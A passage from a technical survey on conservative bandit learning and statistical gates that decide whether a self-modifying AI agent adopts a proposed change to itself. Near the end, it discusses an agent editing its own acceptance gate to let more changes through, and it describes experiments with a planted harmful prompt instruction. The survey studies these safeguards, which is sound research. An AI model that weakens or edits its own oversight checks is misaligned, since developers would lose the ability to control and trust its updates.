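They tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records. Its regret fell about as fast as that of an unconstrained learner and a learner with a cumulative budget. It occasionally broke the per-episode constraint, but much less often than either. On a simulated HIV treatment task, they used neural networks and treated similar states as the same. The method again greatly reduced violations compared with ordinary learning. Its best return was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget, compared with 3.82 million for the ordinary learner and 3.75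 million for one that always stayed conservative. These differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, so this task provides little evidence that exploration improved the return.

### Sharing data

Mixed baseline actions provide little information, so several learners may benefit from pooling their results. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network of N learners whose unknown weights may differ. In each episode, one randomly chosen learner selects an action that they all play. They then repeat the action for several rounds, exchanging results with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the average reward. The floor applies to this average, so an individual learner, such as a hospital whose patients respond unusually, could do worse than its own baseline.

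Averaging over N learners reduces the noise by a factor of √N, and the researchers conclude that regret falls by about the same factor, apart from communication overhead. In their simulations, the error in the estimated weights after 1,000 rounds fell from 0.00326 with one learner to 0.00106 with ten, close to the predicted factor of 3.2. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 reduced the error by only 7%.

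Pooling also did little to help the learners certify new actions. The size of the confidence ellipsoid depends on a noise term and on two other terms that don't shrink as the network grows. With the simulation settings, those two terms add up to about 3.5, while the noise term is at most about 0.07 even for a single learner.

The gain can be larger when learners face separate but related tasks. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* assumes every task's weights are a combination of a few shared patterns. With 100 features, 100 tasks and two patterns, the learners have to estimate two patterns and two numbers per task instead of 10,000 separate weights. The regret over n rounds grows like √(patterns × tasks × n), compared with tasks × features × √n for learning each task separately. In this example, the first expression is about 700 times smaller, ignoring constants.

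The algorithm plays mixed baseline actions for the first √n rounds (100 of 10,000). After that, it plays whichever action has the highest estimated reward, without checking a lower bound. The proof shows that these actions meet the floor if the estimates are accurate enough, but the amount of data needed depends on properties of the unknown weights, so a user can't confirm in advance that the algorithm will have enough. The proof also assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution, independently in each round, which the researchers acknowledge is restrictive once the algorithm chooses actions by their estimated reward. In their experiments, which used synthetic data and film ratings, the algorithm always met the constraint and outperformed the alternatives. But the variance of the noise in the synthetic tests was only one millionth, so even a few trials gave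 almost exact information about the rewards.

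## How much exploration a baseline guarantee permits

Better confidence bounds reduce the number of rounds a conservative learner spends on the baseline, but can't reduce it to zero. Yang and colleagues calculated the minimum from the reward that any ordinary learner loses on hard problems while it finds out which option is best. A conservative learner has to play the baseline for enough rounds to offset that loss.

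### The smallest sufficient budget

Suppose the learner explores in m rounds. On the hardest problems, its regret over those rounds is at least ξ√m, where ξ depends on the kind of problem. With A alternative arms, ξ is roughly √A. The best arm would have earned m(μ0 + Δ0), so the learner earns at most m(μ0 + Δ0) − ξ√m. The constraint requires m(1 − α)μ0. The learner therefore falls short by at least

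ξ√m − m(Δ0 + αμ0).

An expression of the same form limits how much BudgetFirst needs to save, but that expression is an upper bound on a good learner's shortfall, while the one here is a lower bound on any learner's shortfall.

The shortfall grows at first, because √m rises steeply when m is small, and shrinks later as the better arm pays off. It peaks after ξ²/(4(Δ0 + αμ0)²) exploratory rounds, at

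ξ²/(4(Δ0 + αμ0)).

The constraint must hold in every round, so the learner has to earn this amount from the baseline by then. Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget and loses Δ0 compared with the best arm. The regret from baseline rounds is therefore at least

Δ0 × ξ²/(4αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

Take ten alternatives, with μ0 = 0.5, α = 0.05 and Δ0 = 0.1. The shortfall peaks at 20 after 160 exploratory rounds. A baseline round adds 0.025 to the budget, so the learner needs 800 of them, which cost 80 units of reward. Yang and colleagues ignore constant factors, including the 4, and write the extra regret as

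AΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)),

which is 320 in this example. These figures are only orders of magnitude. The proof sets ξ at √(K − 1)/27 for K arms, which would reduce the proven minimum from 80 to about 0.1.

LCBCE, an algorithm from the same paper, applies the budget test of Conservative UCB to any ordinary learner that can put lower bounds on the values of the policies it has tried. For separate arms, LCBCE's regret matches the minimum up to constant and logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need to know Δ0. The budget test in the published pseudocode has a misprint that prevents the algorithm from ever exploring if the first lower bound is zero, but the accompanying text gives the correct condition.

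### What the constraint costs

With A = 10 alternatives, ordinary learning has a regret of about √(AT) over T rounds, or 3,200 over a million rounds. A conservative level of 0.05 increases that regret by 10%. The table shows other levels for the same example, again ignoring constants. Learning breaks even when its total regret equals that of always playing the baseline.

| Conservative level α | Extra regret | Increase over a million rounds | Rounds to break even |
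|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 4% | 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 320 | 10% | 5,600 |
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 60% | 24,000 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 630% | 210,000 |

At α = 0.05, always playing the baseline for 3,200 rounds also adds 320 to regret. Over fewer rounds, it adds less regret than the constraint alone would. The lower bound doesn't apply to such short periods, because a learner can avoid the extra regret by hardly exploring.

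When α is small compared with the gap, the extra regret is about A/(αμ0), so halving α doubles it. Over a million rounds, the extra regret equals the ordinary regret when α is about 0.006. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the total permitted loss stays the same however long the learner runs, and Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard".

A small baseline gap has the opposite effect. With Δ0 = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the extra regret is only 15. The learner needs about 3,800 baseline rounds instead of 800, because a slightly better arm does little to make up for the reward lost while exploring, but each of those rounds loses almost nothing. It is less clear whether the learner should learn at all, since always playing this baseline for a million rounds would lose 1,000, while ordinary learning could lose 3,200 even without a constraint.

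The regret theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't fully support their suggestion that the penalty also stays small if the baseline is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse. They reason that the learner soon discards the worse arms, but the last sum in the theorem includes the best arm, whose term is 6L/(αμ0) however bad the other arms are.

### Linear problems and multi-step tasks

The same argument works for any problem with a known lower bound on ordinary regret, and Yang and colleagues only had to replace ξ. The table uses α = 0.05 and a million rounds or runs. The linear example has d = 10 features and the same rewards as before. The multi-step examples have H = 10 steps per run, a baseline that earns 5 per run and a gap of 1. The tabular task has S = 25 states and A = 4 actions. In the low-rank task, rewards and transitions depend linearly on ten features, so the number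 of states can be unlimited.

| Problem | ξ² | Ordinary regret | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate arms | A | 3,200 | 320 |
| Linear | d² | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Tabular, multi-step | H³SA | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Low-rank, multi-step | d²H³ | 320,000 | 320,000 |

In the multi-step examples, the constraint doubles the regret over a million runs. Over the first 320,000 runs, always using the baseline would incur no more regret than the constraint adds.

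Known algorithms match the minimum in the first three rows, apart from constants and logarithms. For tabular tasks, LCBCE reduced the bound on extra regret by a factor of SH² (2,500 in this example) compared with an earlier algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues. For low-rank tasks, the best proven bound on extra regret is still dH times the minimum, a factor of 100 here. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary learner, since nobody had shown how to reach the minimum for these tasks even without a constraint.

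These minimums assume that running the baseline gives the learner no information about the alternatives. The linear version treats the baseline's reward as unrelated to the unknown weights, and the multi-step version treats a baseline run as a fixed reward that ends the run immediately. But a hospital that follows its usual treatment still observes how patients respond at each stage. A learner that uses such records might need less exploration than the table indicates.

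For learning from preferences, Deb and colleagues prove that the extra regret stays below a limit that doesn't grow with time. This limit is proportional to Δ/α², where Δ is the largest baseline gap, so reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by 25, while the extra regret in the ten-arm example rises only sixfold. Because this is only an upper limit, the actual extra regret from learning from preferences may be smaller.

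### Checking only the last round

The first lower bound for conservative bandits came from Wu and colleagues in 2016. For K alternatives and n rounds, they proved that some set of arms forces a regret of at least the larger of

K/(51αμ0) and √(Kn)/7.2.

This bound does not include the baseline gap, Δ0. Its α-dependent term comes from hard cases where Δ0 is more than ten times αμ0, and there the newer formula of Yang and colleagues gives nearly the same answer. Their formula also covers small gaps, where the constraint adds less regret.

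The 2016 proof uses the constraint only in the final round. A company that checks its total once, after five years, therefore can't get a better worst-case guarantee than one that checks every day, apart from constants and logarithms. This seems to conflict with Garcelon and colleagues' result that infrequent checks can remove the extra regret.

The size of α explains the difference. With α = 0.05 and ten alternatives, the learner may lose 25,000 over a million rounds, far more than the 3,200 it would lose through ordinary learning, so a single check at the end wouldn't restrict it. Checking every round adds about 320, too little to change the total's order of magnitude. With α = 0.0005, the permitted loss is only 250, so even a single check at the end restricts the learner severely. Under the 2016 formula, regret is then at least 780, compared with 440 without the constraint.

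Wu and colleagues add that enforcing the constraint in every round usually does much worse in practice, because the learner can't explore early. Their bound describes only the hardest set of arms. They left open how much regret is unavoidable for a particular set of arms. Yang and colleagues still listed a related question as open in 2022.

### A fixed sum instead of a percentage

A percentage constraint becomes easier to meet over time because the permitted loss grows with every round. A company might prefer to limit its total loss to a fixed amount, such as 100 units, however long it experiments. Lattimore showed that a fixed limit leads to much higher worst-case regret against the other options.

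Let B0 be the most that a learner can lose on average compared with always playing the baseline, and B the same limit for each of K alternatives. Over n rounds, and apart from constant factors, the learner can guarantee these limits only if

B0 × B ≥ Kn.

With ten alternatives and a million rounds, treating every arm equally gives each a limit of about 3,200. Lowering the baseline's limit to 1,000 raises the alternatives' limits to 10,000, and lowering it to 100 raises them to 100,000. Lowering it to 10 raises them to a million, which equals the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

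Suppose the learner must lose at most 10,000 units compared with any alternative. If one alternative is better than every other arm by 0.04, the learner has to play it in at least three quarters of the million rounds. But the same arm might instead be worse than the baseline by 0.04, and the learner must try it about 156 times to tell these cases apart reliably enough. If the arm is worse, those trials lose about 6 units. Trying ten such arms loses about 62 units.

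In general, the regret for each alternative is at least n/(16B). The published proof has 8 instead of 16 because it omits a square in one step, but this changes only the constant. *Causal Bandits* (2024) has a similar product rule for learners that aim for lower regret when a problem has a helpful causal structure.

The trade-off arises because the learner must try an arm to learn about it. In an example from *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), an investor can instead see every asset's returns without buying any. Such a learner can protect one option with little extra regret relative to the others. It gives each option a starting weight ρ, and its regret relative to that option over n rounds is at most about √(n ln(1/ρ)). Suppose the learner has 11 options and puts all but a millionth of the weight on the baseline. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 1 relative to the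 baseline and about 4,000 relative to the others, compared with 1,500 for every option under equal weights.

### Baselines that already explore

Lattimore's trade-off applies to a baseline that always plays the same arm. A baseline that plays every arm at least 1% of the time will try each one about 10,000 times or more in a million rounds, far more than the 156 trials per arm that were enough in the example above.

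Müller and colleagues, whose algorithm needs a baseline that plays every arm with some probability, prove a lower bound on regret. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. Any learner that keeps its average loss relative to the baseline below a constant has worst-case regret of at least about √(T/p) over T rounds. With p = 0.01 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 10,000 and their algorithm's upper bound is about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the baseline never plays some arms, the learner can exclude them and keep the same protection, but it then competes only with the best of the remaining arms.

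The original motivation was a repeated two-player game in which both sides have the same chances. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even a weak one. A learner that uses this strategy as its baseline can exploit a predictable opponent while risking an expected total loss of at most 1 unit.

DUET, the October 2026 algorithm of Hu and colleagues, has a looser limit on average loss to the baseline. For a simple choice among ten arms with p = 0.01, the limit is 62 units over a million rounds and 82 over a billion. Its learning guarantee is much weaker at this scale. Even with a leading constant of 1, the limit on regret against an adversary is about 540 million after a million rounds, far more than the largest possible loss of one million.

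Hu and colleagues also prove that the baseline has to try every arm. If it never plays one of two arms, a learner that loses at most B to the baseline will, in the worst case, lose at least T/(330B) to the best arm over T rounds. With B = 20 and a billion rounds, that is about 150,000, nearly five times √T. With a million rounds, it is only about 150, so the bound matters mainly over very long periods.

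### Finding the best arm on a regret budget

A company that wants to run an experiment, choose a winner and stop cares about the chance of choosing correctly, which can conflict with keeping regret low during the experiment. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) studies this conflict without a baseline. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, limit the loss relative to a baseline whose average reward is already known. The learner has a maximum number of trials, and its total reward may never fall more than a fixed amount below what the baseline would have earned on average.

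A trial that earns more than the baseline's average adds to the budget, and exploration uses less of the budget as the learner eliminates bad arms. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 on average and four other arms earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Trying all four equally often loses an average of 0.1 per trial relative to the baseline. After the learner drops the two worst, trying the other two equally often gains an average of 0.05 per trial.

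SHPRR uses this pattern. It works in phases, tries all the remaining arms in turn during each phase, and then drops the half with the lowest averages. It allocates the budget in proportion to the number of remaining arms raised to a power r between 0 and 1, and carries any unspent budget forward. With 16 arms, the four phases test 16, 8, 4 and 2 arms:

| Power r | 16 arms | 8 arms | 4 arms | 2 arms |
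|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |

Nouli and colleagues compared SHPRR with an existing method that divides the budget equally and two that stop when the budget runs out, running each method 500 times per problem. On one set of simulated arms, SHPRR with r = 0.9 found the best arm in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for equal division and 46% and 3% for the other two. When a single arm was better than a group of equally poor ones, one of the methods that stop when the budget runs out did best, with 99.8% compared with about 90% for SHPRR. Eliminating some of the poor arms in that problem hardly changes the average cost of a trial, so spending more at the start has little benefit.

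The experiments also used votes on thousands of cartoon captions from three *New Yorker* contests, and records of online advertisements. A power of 0.5 gave the highest success rates, between 53% and 72%, on three of these four datasets. Putting more of the budget into the early phases raised the success rate on the remaining contest but lowered it on the other two.

The theorem doesn't explain these results. The budget for the caption contests was 1.6 units per caption. With that budget, the formula guarantees at most 0.27 trials of each caption in the first phase, and its upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice is far above 1. The theorem also covers a version that eliminates arms using only the current phase's data, while the tested version used all the data so far. Standard methods for proving lower bounds don't directly apply because good arms replenish the budget, and Nouli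 and colleagues leave open the minimum budget the task requires.

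## Repeated updates and AI agents that modify themselves

An AI agent here is a language model together with the prompts, memory, tools and code that let it carry out tasks. Some agents keep rewriting these parts, so they never reach a final policy. Each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next change. If every change has to pass a statistical test, the agent can improve only as fast as it gathers evidence.

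### The evidence needed for one update

Suppose an agent proposes a new prompt, and its developers run the old and new versions on the same tasks. A task scores 1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. If the versions differ on a quarter of the tasks, these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. By the usual normal approximation, certifying a gain g takes

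n = ( (z + 0.84) × 0.5 / g )²

tasks. Here z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and the 0.84 gives a real gain of this size an 80% chance of passing. A gain of two percentage points takes about 3,900 tasks and a gain of one point about 15,500.

The gain has to be about 2.5 times the standard error, which is 0.5/√n. A gain half as large requires half the standard error, which takes four times as many tasks.

Additional attempts cost much less. If 100 attempts share δ equally, each has an error limit of 0.0005, which raises z to 3.29. The tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply that z² grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds about 3,400 tasks to the test for a two-point gain:

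| Attempts sharing δ = 0.05 | Tasks per attempt, 2-point gain | Tasks per attempt, 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 15,500 |
| 10 | 7,300 | 29,200 |
| 100 | 10,700 | 42,700 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 56,000 |

Failed attempts need data too. If one proposal in ten is a real two-point improvement and the rest are useless, an accepted update takes 12.5 attempts on average, or about 134,000 tasks. Improving the agent by ten points takes five such updates, or about 670,000 tasks.

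A test that doesn't rely on the normal approximation needs more tasks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. By that formula, certifying a two-point gain takes about 45,000 tasks in a single attempt, and 81,000 if 100 attempts share δ.

### Looking more than once

Developers would like to stop a test as soon as the result is clear, but the 5% error rate of an ordinary test applies to a single check on a sample of fixed size. The average score of a useless candidate drifts above and below zero as results come in, so each additional check gives it another chance to pass by luck. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches gives a useless candidate about a 17% chance of passing, and with unlimited checks it is certain to pass eventually.

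A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A simple way to build one is to give look number j an error limit of δ/(j(j + 1)). For δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.05. Suppose developers check after every 1,000 tasks and the observed gain stays at two points. The ordinary lower bound rises above zero at the second look, while the confidence sequence's lower bound does so at the sixth. In return for the longer wait, the developers may stop at any look or continue longer than planned.

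An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the current version. One example is the gambler's wealth in the betting bounds described earlier. Developers can compare it with the threshold 1/δ after every task.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simple version of this bet for AI agents. The gambler ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, it stakes half its wealth on the new version, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins in a row turn 1 unit into 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20 for δ = 0.05, so the agent adopts the new version. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins.

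The size of the stake affects which improvements can pass. In the example of a two-point gain, the new version wins 54% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. A gambler who always stakes half their wealth must win more than 63% of the time, or that wealth shrinks in the long run. The two-point improvement therefore has at most about a 12% chance of ever passing, however many tasks the developers run. With a stake of 8%, it would pass after about 3,700 tasks on average, but choosing that stake requires a good guess of the gain's size.

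### Spending an error budget

Confidence sequences and e-values stay valid when one candidate is tested repeatedly, but they don't account for testing several candidates in turn. This is why the corrected guarantee for Daedalus weakens to kδ after k rounds. An error budget solves this problem by dividing one δ among all the tests in a run.

If the number of tests is not known in advance, attempt k can receive δ/(k(k + 1)) of the error budget, as in the confidence sequence. Detecting a two-point gain then takes about 4,900 tasks on the first attempt, 10,800 on the tenth and 17,300 on the hundredth. Each attempt uses up its share whether the candidate is accepted or rejected, so the error budget only shrinks, unlike an exploration budget, which grows when the learner does well.

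### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most self-modifying agents use a simpler rule, which ZayxShawn calls greedy acceptance. The agent tries each change on a small set of development tasks and keeps it if the score goes up. Because it reuses the same tasks, it tends to collect changes that suit those tasks by chance.

ZayxShawn tested this on small language models that solved school mathematics problems, while a separate language model proposed changes to their prompts. The development set had 40 problems. An audit then compared each accepted version with the previous one on 120 other problems, and a change counted as false if accuracy did not rise. In one set of experiments, the models' answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them counted as false in the audit. PACE and two other statistical gates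 each made fewer than one change per run.

Under greedy acceptance, accuracy fell by 4.9 points in the smallest model and stayed the same in the largest, although all of the largest model's changes were false according to the audit. A false change may be useless rather than harmful. Each result comes from only three runs.

The contrast shows that the gates protect an agent from noise, but a rule that rejected every change would have done equally well. ZayxShawn therefore ran experiments with a harmful instruction planted in the prompt. Removing it raised accuracy by 57 points in one model and 74 in another. PACE accepted only the removal in all five runs with each model. Greedy acceptance gained the same 57 points in the first model but an average of only 54 in the second, because it accepted harmful changes that caused large losses in some runs.

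Removing a milder instruction was worth about 18 points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, while PACE gained only 14, a substantial loss given that the improvement was nine times the size of the one in the earlier calculation. To reach the threshold of 20, a candidate must be ahead by at least eight tasks, which is 20 points if the test uses each of the 40 problems once. The experiments show that PACE protects the agent, but this arithmetic implies that once the large improvements are gone, an agent that could improve only by two points at a time would almost never change.

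PACE also limits the error only for each candidate separately, so with 100 useless candidates, it could accept five on average. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds, but the corrected test sometimes rejected even the planted improvement.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds protection for tasks that the agent can already solve. Its gate also counts wins and losses on tasks where the versions' results differ, but applies an exact test to a fixed set of tasks. With equal weights, five wins and three losses fail because a fair coin would do at least as well 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses pass because a fair coin would do that well only 0.4% of the time. Developers can give losses more weight. If a loss counts twice as much as a win, eight wins and no losses still pass at the 5% level, but ten wins and one loss do not. A separate limit caps the share of previously solved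 tasks that a change may break.

SAGE was compared with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four language models, with the same method proposing the changes. Changes accepted by the greedy rule made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it had already solved. SAGE lowered this share in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and had the highest final score in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. The comparison of wins and losses accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.5.

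In these experiments, rejecting more changes led to more improvement. But Wang, Xia and colleagues did not measure how many real improvements SAGE rejected, and they acknowledge that it can miss small, consistent ones. Like PACE, SAGE does not control the error over a whole run.

### Protecting a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) does control that error. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test. It chooses a candidate before drawing new data, compares it with the current version on that data, and allots the test part of a total error probability δ. The probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most δ for the whole run.

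Wu, Yin and colleagues first tested SGM on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when calculating an integral. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. A rule that accepted any change with a better score on eight sampled tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. SGM made none, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler rule, but it used almost nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level, without a shared error budget, also prevented all harmful changes and used fewer evaluations than SGM.

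In another simulation, the real improvements were 0.05 or 0.10 in size and were measured from noisy results of +1 or −1. Each run contained about 18 of them. SGM accepted an average of 0.32 per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests at the 5% level. It reduced the share of runs with an error from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the errors it prevented came from accepting changes that had no effect. SGM's stricter guarantee mostly held back progress in this simulation, and the separate tests ended with about four times the total improvement.

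Part of the loss came from a limit of 512 observations per test. With the full 5% error limit, SGM's test would detect an improvement of 0.10 in 29% of cases. By the tenth attempt, the shrinking error limit reduced this to 4.6%. Even the best possible test would have detected the improvement in only 15% of cases, so a better formula could not have solved the problem without more data.

SGM has also accepted an update in a real training loop. The proposal was to continue training an image classifier at a lower learning rate, which means smaller training steps. Of 25,000 randomly drawn images, 3,941 were classified correctly only by the new version and 954 only by the old one. SGM accepted this gain of 11.9 percentage points and continued from the new version. It rejected the next proposal, which had 401 wins and 405 losses. On separate images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better,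 so rejecting it sacrificed very little accuracy. Wu, Yin and colleagues now describe their earlier and longer training runs as exploratory, because their records don't show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

They also prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of results of +1 or −1, and the error limits add up to a finite δ, then the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even if the agent goes on finding real improvements forever. This is because later error limits become so small that a fixed amount of evidence can hardly ever meet them. With 512 results per test, the proven maximum for the expected number of updates is far too large to be used to predict when progress would stop. An agent can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later updates.

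*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM. The method runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and computes a confidence sequence for the difference in their rewards. It then subtracts an allowance in case the change alters the situations the agent will face. The agent adopts the change if the result is better than a small permitted loss, and an error budget covers the series of changes.

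Sengupta acknowledges that this gate may reject changes indefinitely and that nobody has proved the complete system safe. The system also includes methods for searching for and checking solutions. With two strong language models, it solved four or five more of 52 software repair tasks than a control version did. But Sengupta left the gate out of those runs because it took too long, so they don't show how many errors the gate prevents or how many improvements it misses.

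### Accepting a share of mistakes

For an agent that makes many updates, a limit on the share of bad ones may be more useful than a guarantee against any. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a method, TRUST, that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the previous version by at least a margin ε. The main experiments allowed a share of 30% and set ε to 10 points.

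The method uses an e-value and an error budget that becomes less restrictive after each accepted update. With the budget divided equally over 30 rounds, the first update has an error limit of 0.01, so its e-value must reach 100. The threshold falls to 50 after one accepted update and to 20 after four, because one mistake is a smaller share of five updates than of one. A language model can assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its predictions are poor.

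The test accepts a candidate given evidence that it is less than ε worse than the current version, so a candidate that is equal or slightly worse can pass. This makes real improvements easier to accept, but the guarantee doesn't count a loss of nine points as a mistake. The guarantee also relies on an allowance for reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining the correct allowance from data.

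They compared TRUST with greedy acceptance, PACE and two versions of SGM. Agents based on two language models edited their own prompts, memory and procedures for 30 rounds on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. The table averages the six combinations of model and task set:

| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Real improvements accepted | Largest fall during the run (points) |
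|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 46% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 3% | 14% | 0.05 |

Both versions of SGM stagnated. The experiments had only 200 validation tasks, and even with all of them, a Hoeffding test at an error limit of 0.025 would require an observed gain of more than 19 points.

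PACE rejected 92% of the real improvements but still gained almost as much as the greedy rule. Many of the rejected improvements were probably small or repeated a gain the agent already had. The greedy rule accepted half of the real improvements but lost part of their value through bad updates. Counting missed improvements therefore exaggerates the harm a gate does, and the final gain is a better measure.

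TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The greedy rule gained more than TRUST in two of the six. All these agents started with a lot of room for improvement, so a few large updates were enough. The results are weaker evidence about agents that can improve only by a point or two at a time.

### Small losses that add up

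Tolerating small losses is risky when each update becomes the baseline for the next. If each update may lose up to five points on some kind of task, ten updates can lose 50. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out that Feng, Emerson and Simon described this problem for medical software in 2021 and called it "bio-creep".

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) prevents such losses by comparing the agent's score in each task category with a reference, which can be its score at the start or its best score so far. The agent accepts a change if its average score rises by at least a set margin and no category falls below its reference by more than a set tolerance. If the margin is larger than the estimation error, every accepted change improves the true average. With a fixed reference, no category can lose more than the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many updates the agent accepts.

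In simulations that met the conditions of the theorems, none of 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. But the guarantee required a lot of data. With 100 tasks in each of six categories, the margin had to be 19 points, and the rule accepted one change in 18,000 runs. Hamm and Zhang also compared the version that uses the starting scores with one that used the exact value of every score. With moderate conflict between categories, the first version achieved 42% of the possible gain with 1,200 tasks per category and 86% with 20,000 per category, or 120,000 tasks for every decision.

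They also tested smaller margins, which the theorems do not cover, on a language model that rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. In 13 of 30 runs without a check on each category, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score. In one run, a single change raised the average from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. Every such loss had disappeared by the end of the run, so an evaluation of the final prompt would have missed all of them. When each category was checked against a fixed reference, none of the 30 runs had such a loss. The greedy rule gained 44 points, compared with 37 when the reference was the starting scores and 34 when it was the best scores.

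Another experiment began with a prompt that already solved 78% of the problems, so only small gains remained. Without a margin, the average fell by more than two points at some stage in seven of ten runs, and 54 of 120 accepted changes brought no gain. A margin of one standard error prevented these falls and kept nearly all of the gain (3.4 points, compared with 3.7 without a margin). A margin of two standard errors reduced the gain to 1.3 points, and two of the ten runs accepted no changes.

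When the reference has to change, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one. The permitted losses then add up to a known limit. For example, if an update may score up to five points below the current reference, and the reference changes three times with a loss of up to two points each time, no tested ability can fall more than 11 points below its original level, as long as all the bounds hold.

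### Reused tasks and biased judges

An agent that tests every change on fresh tasks needs a lot of them. Hamm and Zhang show that it can reuse one hidden set of tasks if it learns only whether each change passed. With six categories, 100 decisions and at most ten accepted changes, the hidden set has to be about five times as large as a fresh set for one decision. This one set replaces 100 fresh sets. It reduces the number of tasks needed but not the computing time, because the agent has to run every candidate on the larger set.

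An agent that can see the validation tasks may fit its changes to them. With ten validation tasks per category, the prompt-editing agent's measured gain was higher than its true gain by 6.8 points when it could see the tasks and by 4.6 when it could not. With 40 tasks per category, the measured gain was close to the true gain in both cases.

Testing an agent on more tasks does not help if the judge of its answers is biased. Lonkar has a more reliable evaluator score a separate sample for each candidate, calculates an upper bound on how much the usual judge overrates that candidate, and subtracts the bound. In a simulation, harmful candidates were ten points worse than the current version, but the judge overrated candidates by 25 points. At least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 of 3,000 runs without the correction, and in none with it.

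The correction also led the test to reject many real improvements. Beneficial candidates were 25 points better than the current version, but only 53% to 76% of them passed with 5,000 tasks in each sample, depending on the judge's bias. All of them passed with 20,000. Smaller gains take much more evidence. Under Lonkar's formula, about 390,000 ordinary evaluations and 1.6 million paired with the more reliable evaluator are enough to detect an improvement two points above the required threshold with high probability. These figures are for the first candidate in a run with one measure to improve and one to protect.

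### How far an agent may change

An agent that keeps enlarging the range of programs it can become may lose the ability to learn reliably, even with fixed tasks and an unbiased judge. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available programs can label in every possible way. A set of programs that can produce any labels for 1,000 examples can fit those examples perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones.

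Under one theorem, a self-modifying agent is guaranteed to learn from a limited sample, whatever the data are like, only if the VC dimension of every version it could become stays below a fixed limit. An agent that fits curves to data and adds a term whenever this improves the fit would eventually exceed any such limit. The theorem covers the worst possible data, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still learn well on the tasks it faces.

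Their safeguard, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it keeps the agent within a family chosen in advance and improves the validation score by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε bounds the estimation error for every program in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the validation data for any number of changes. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20%, the best program in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most ten updates.

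The allowance can be large. Ignoring constants, a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 validation examples give an ε of about 0.1, so a candidate has to score at least 20 points better before it can pass. Reducing 2ε to one point would take about four million examples.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can edit the gate, since weakening it would let the agent accept more changes that look useful. Wang, Dorchen and Jin conclude that the gate must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by another gate, which then needs protection itself. In SGM, Wu, Yin and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget outside the part that the agent may modify.

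## What a guarantee on average return leaves out

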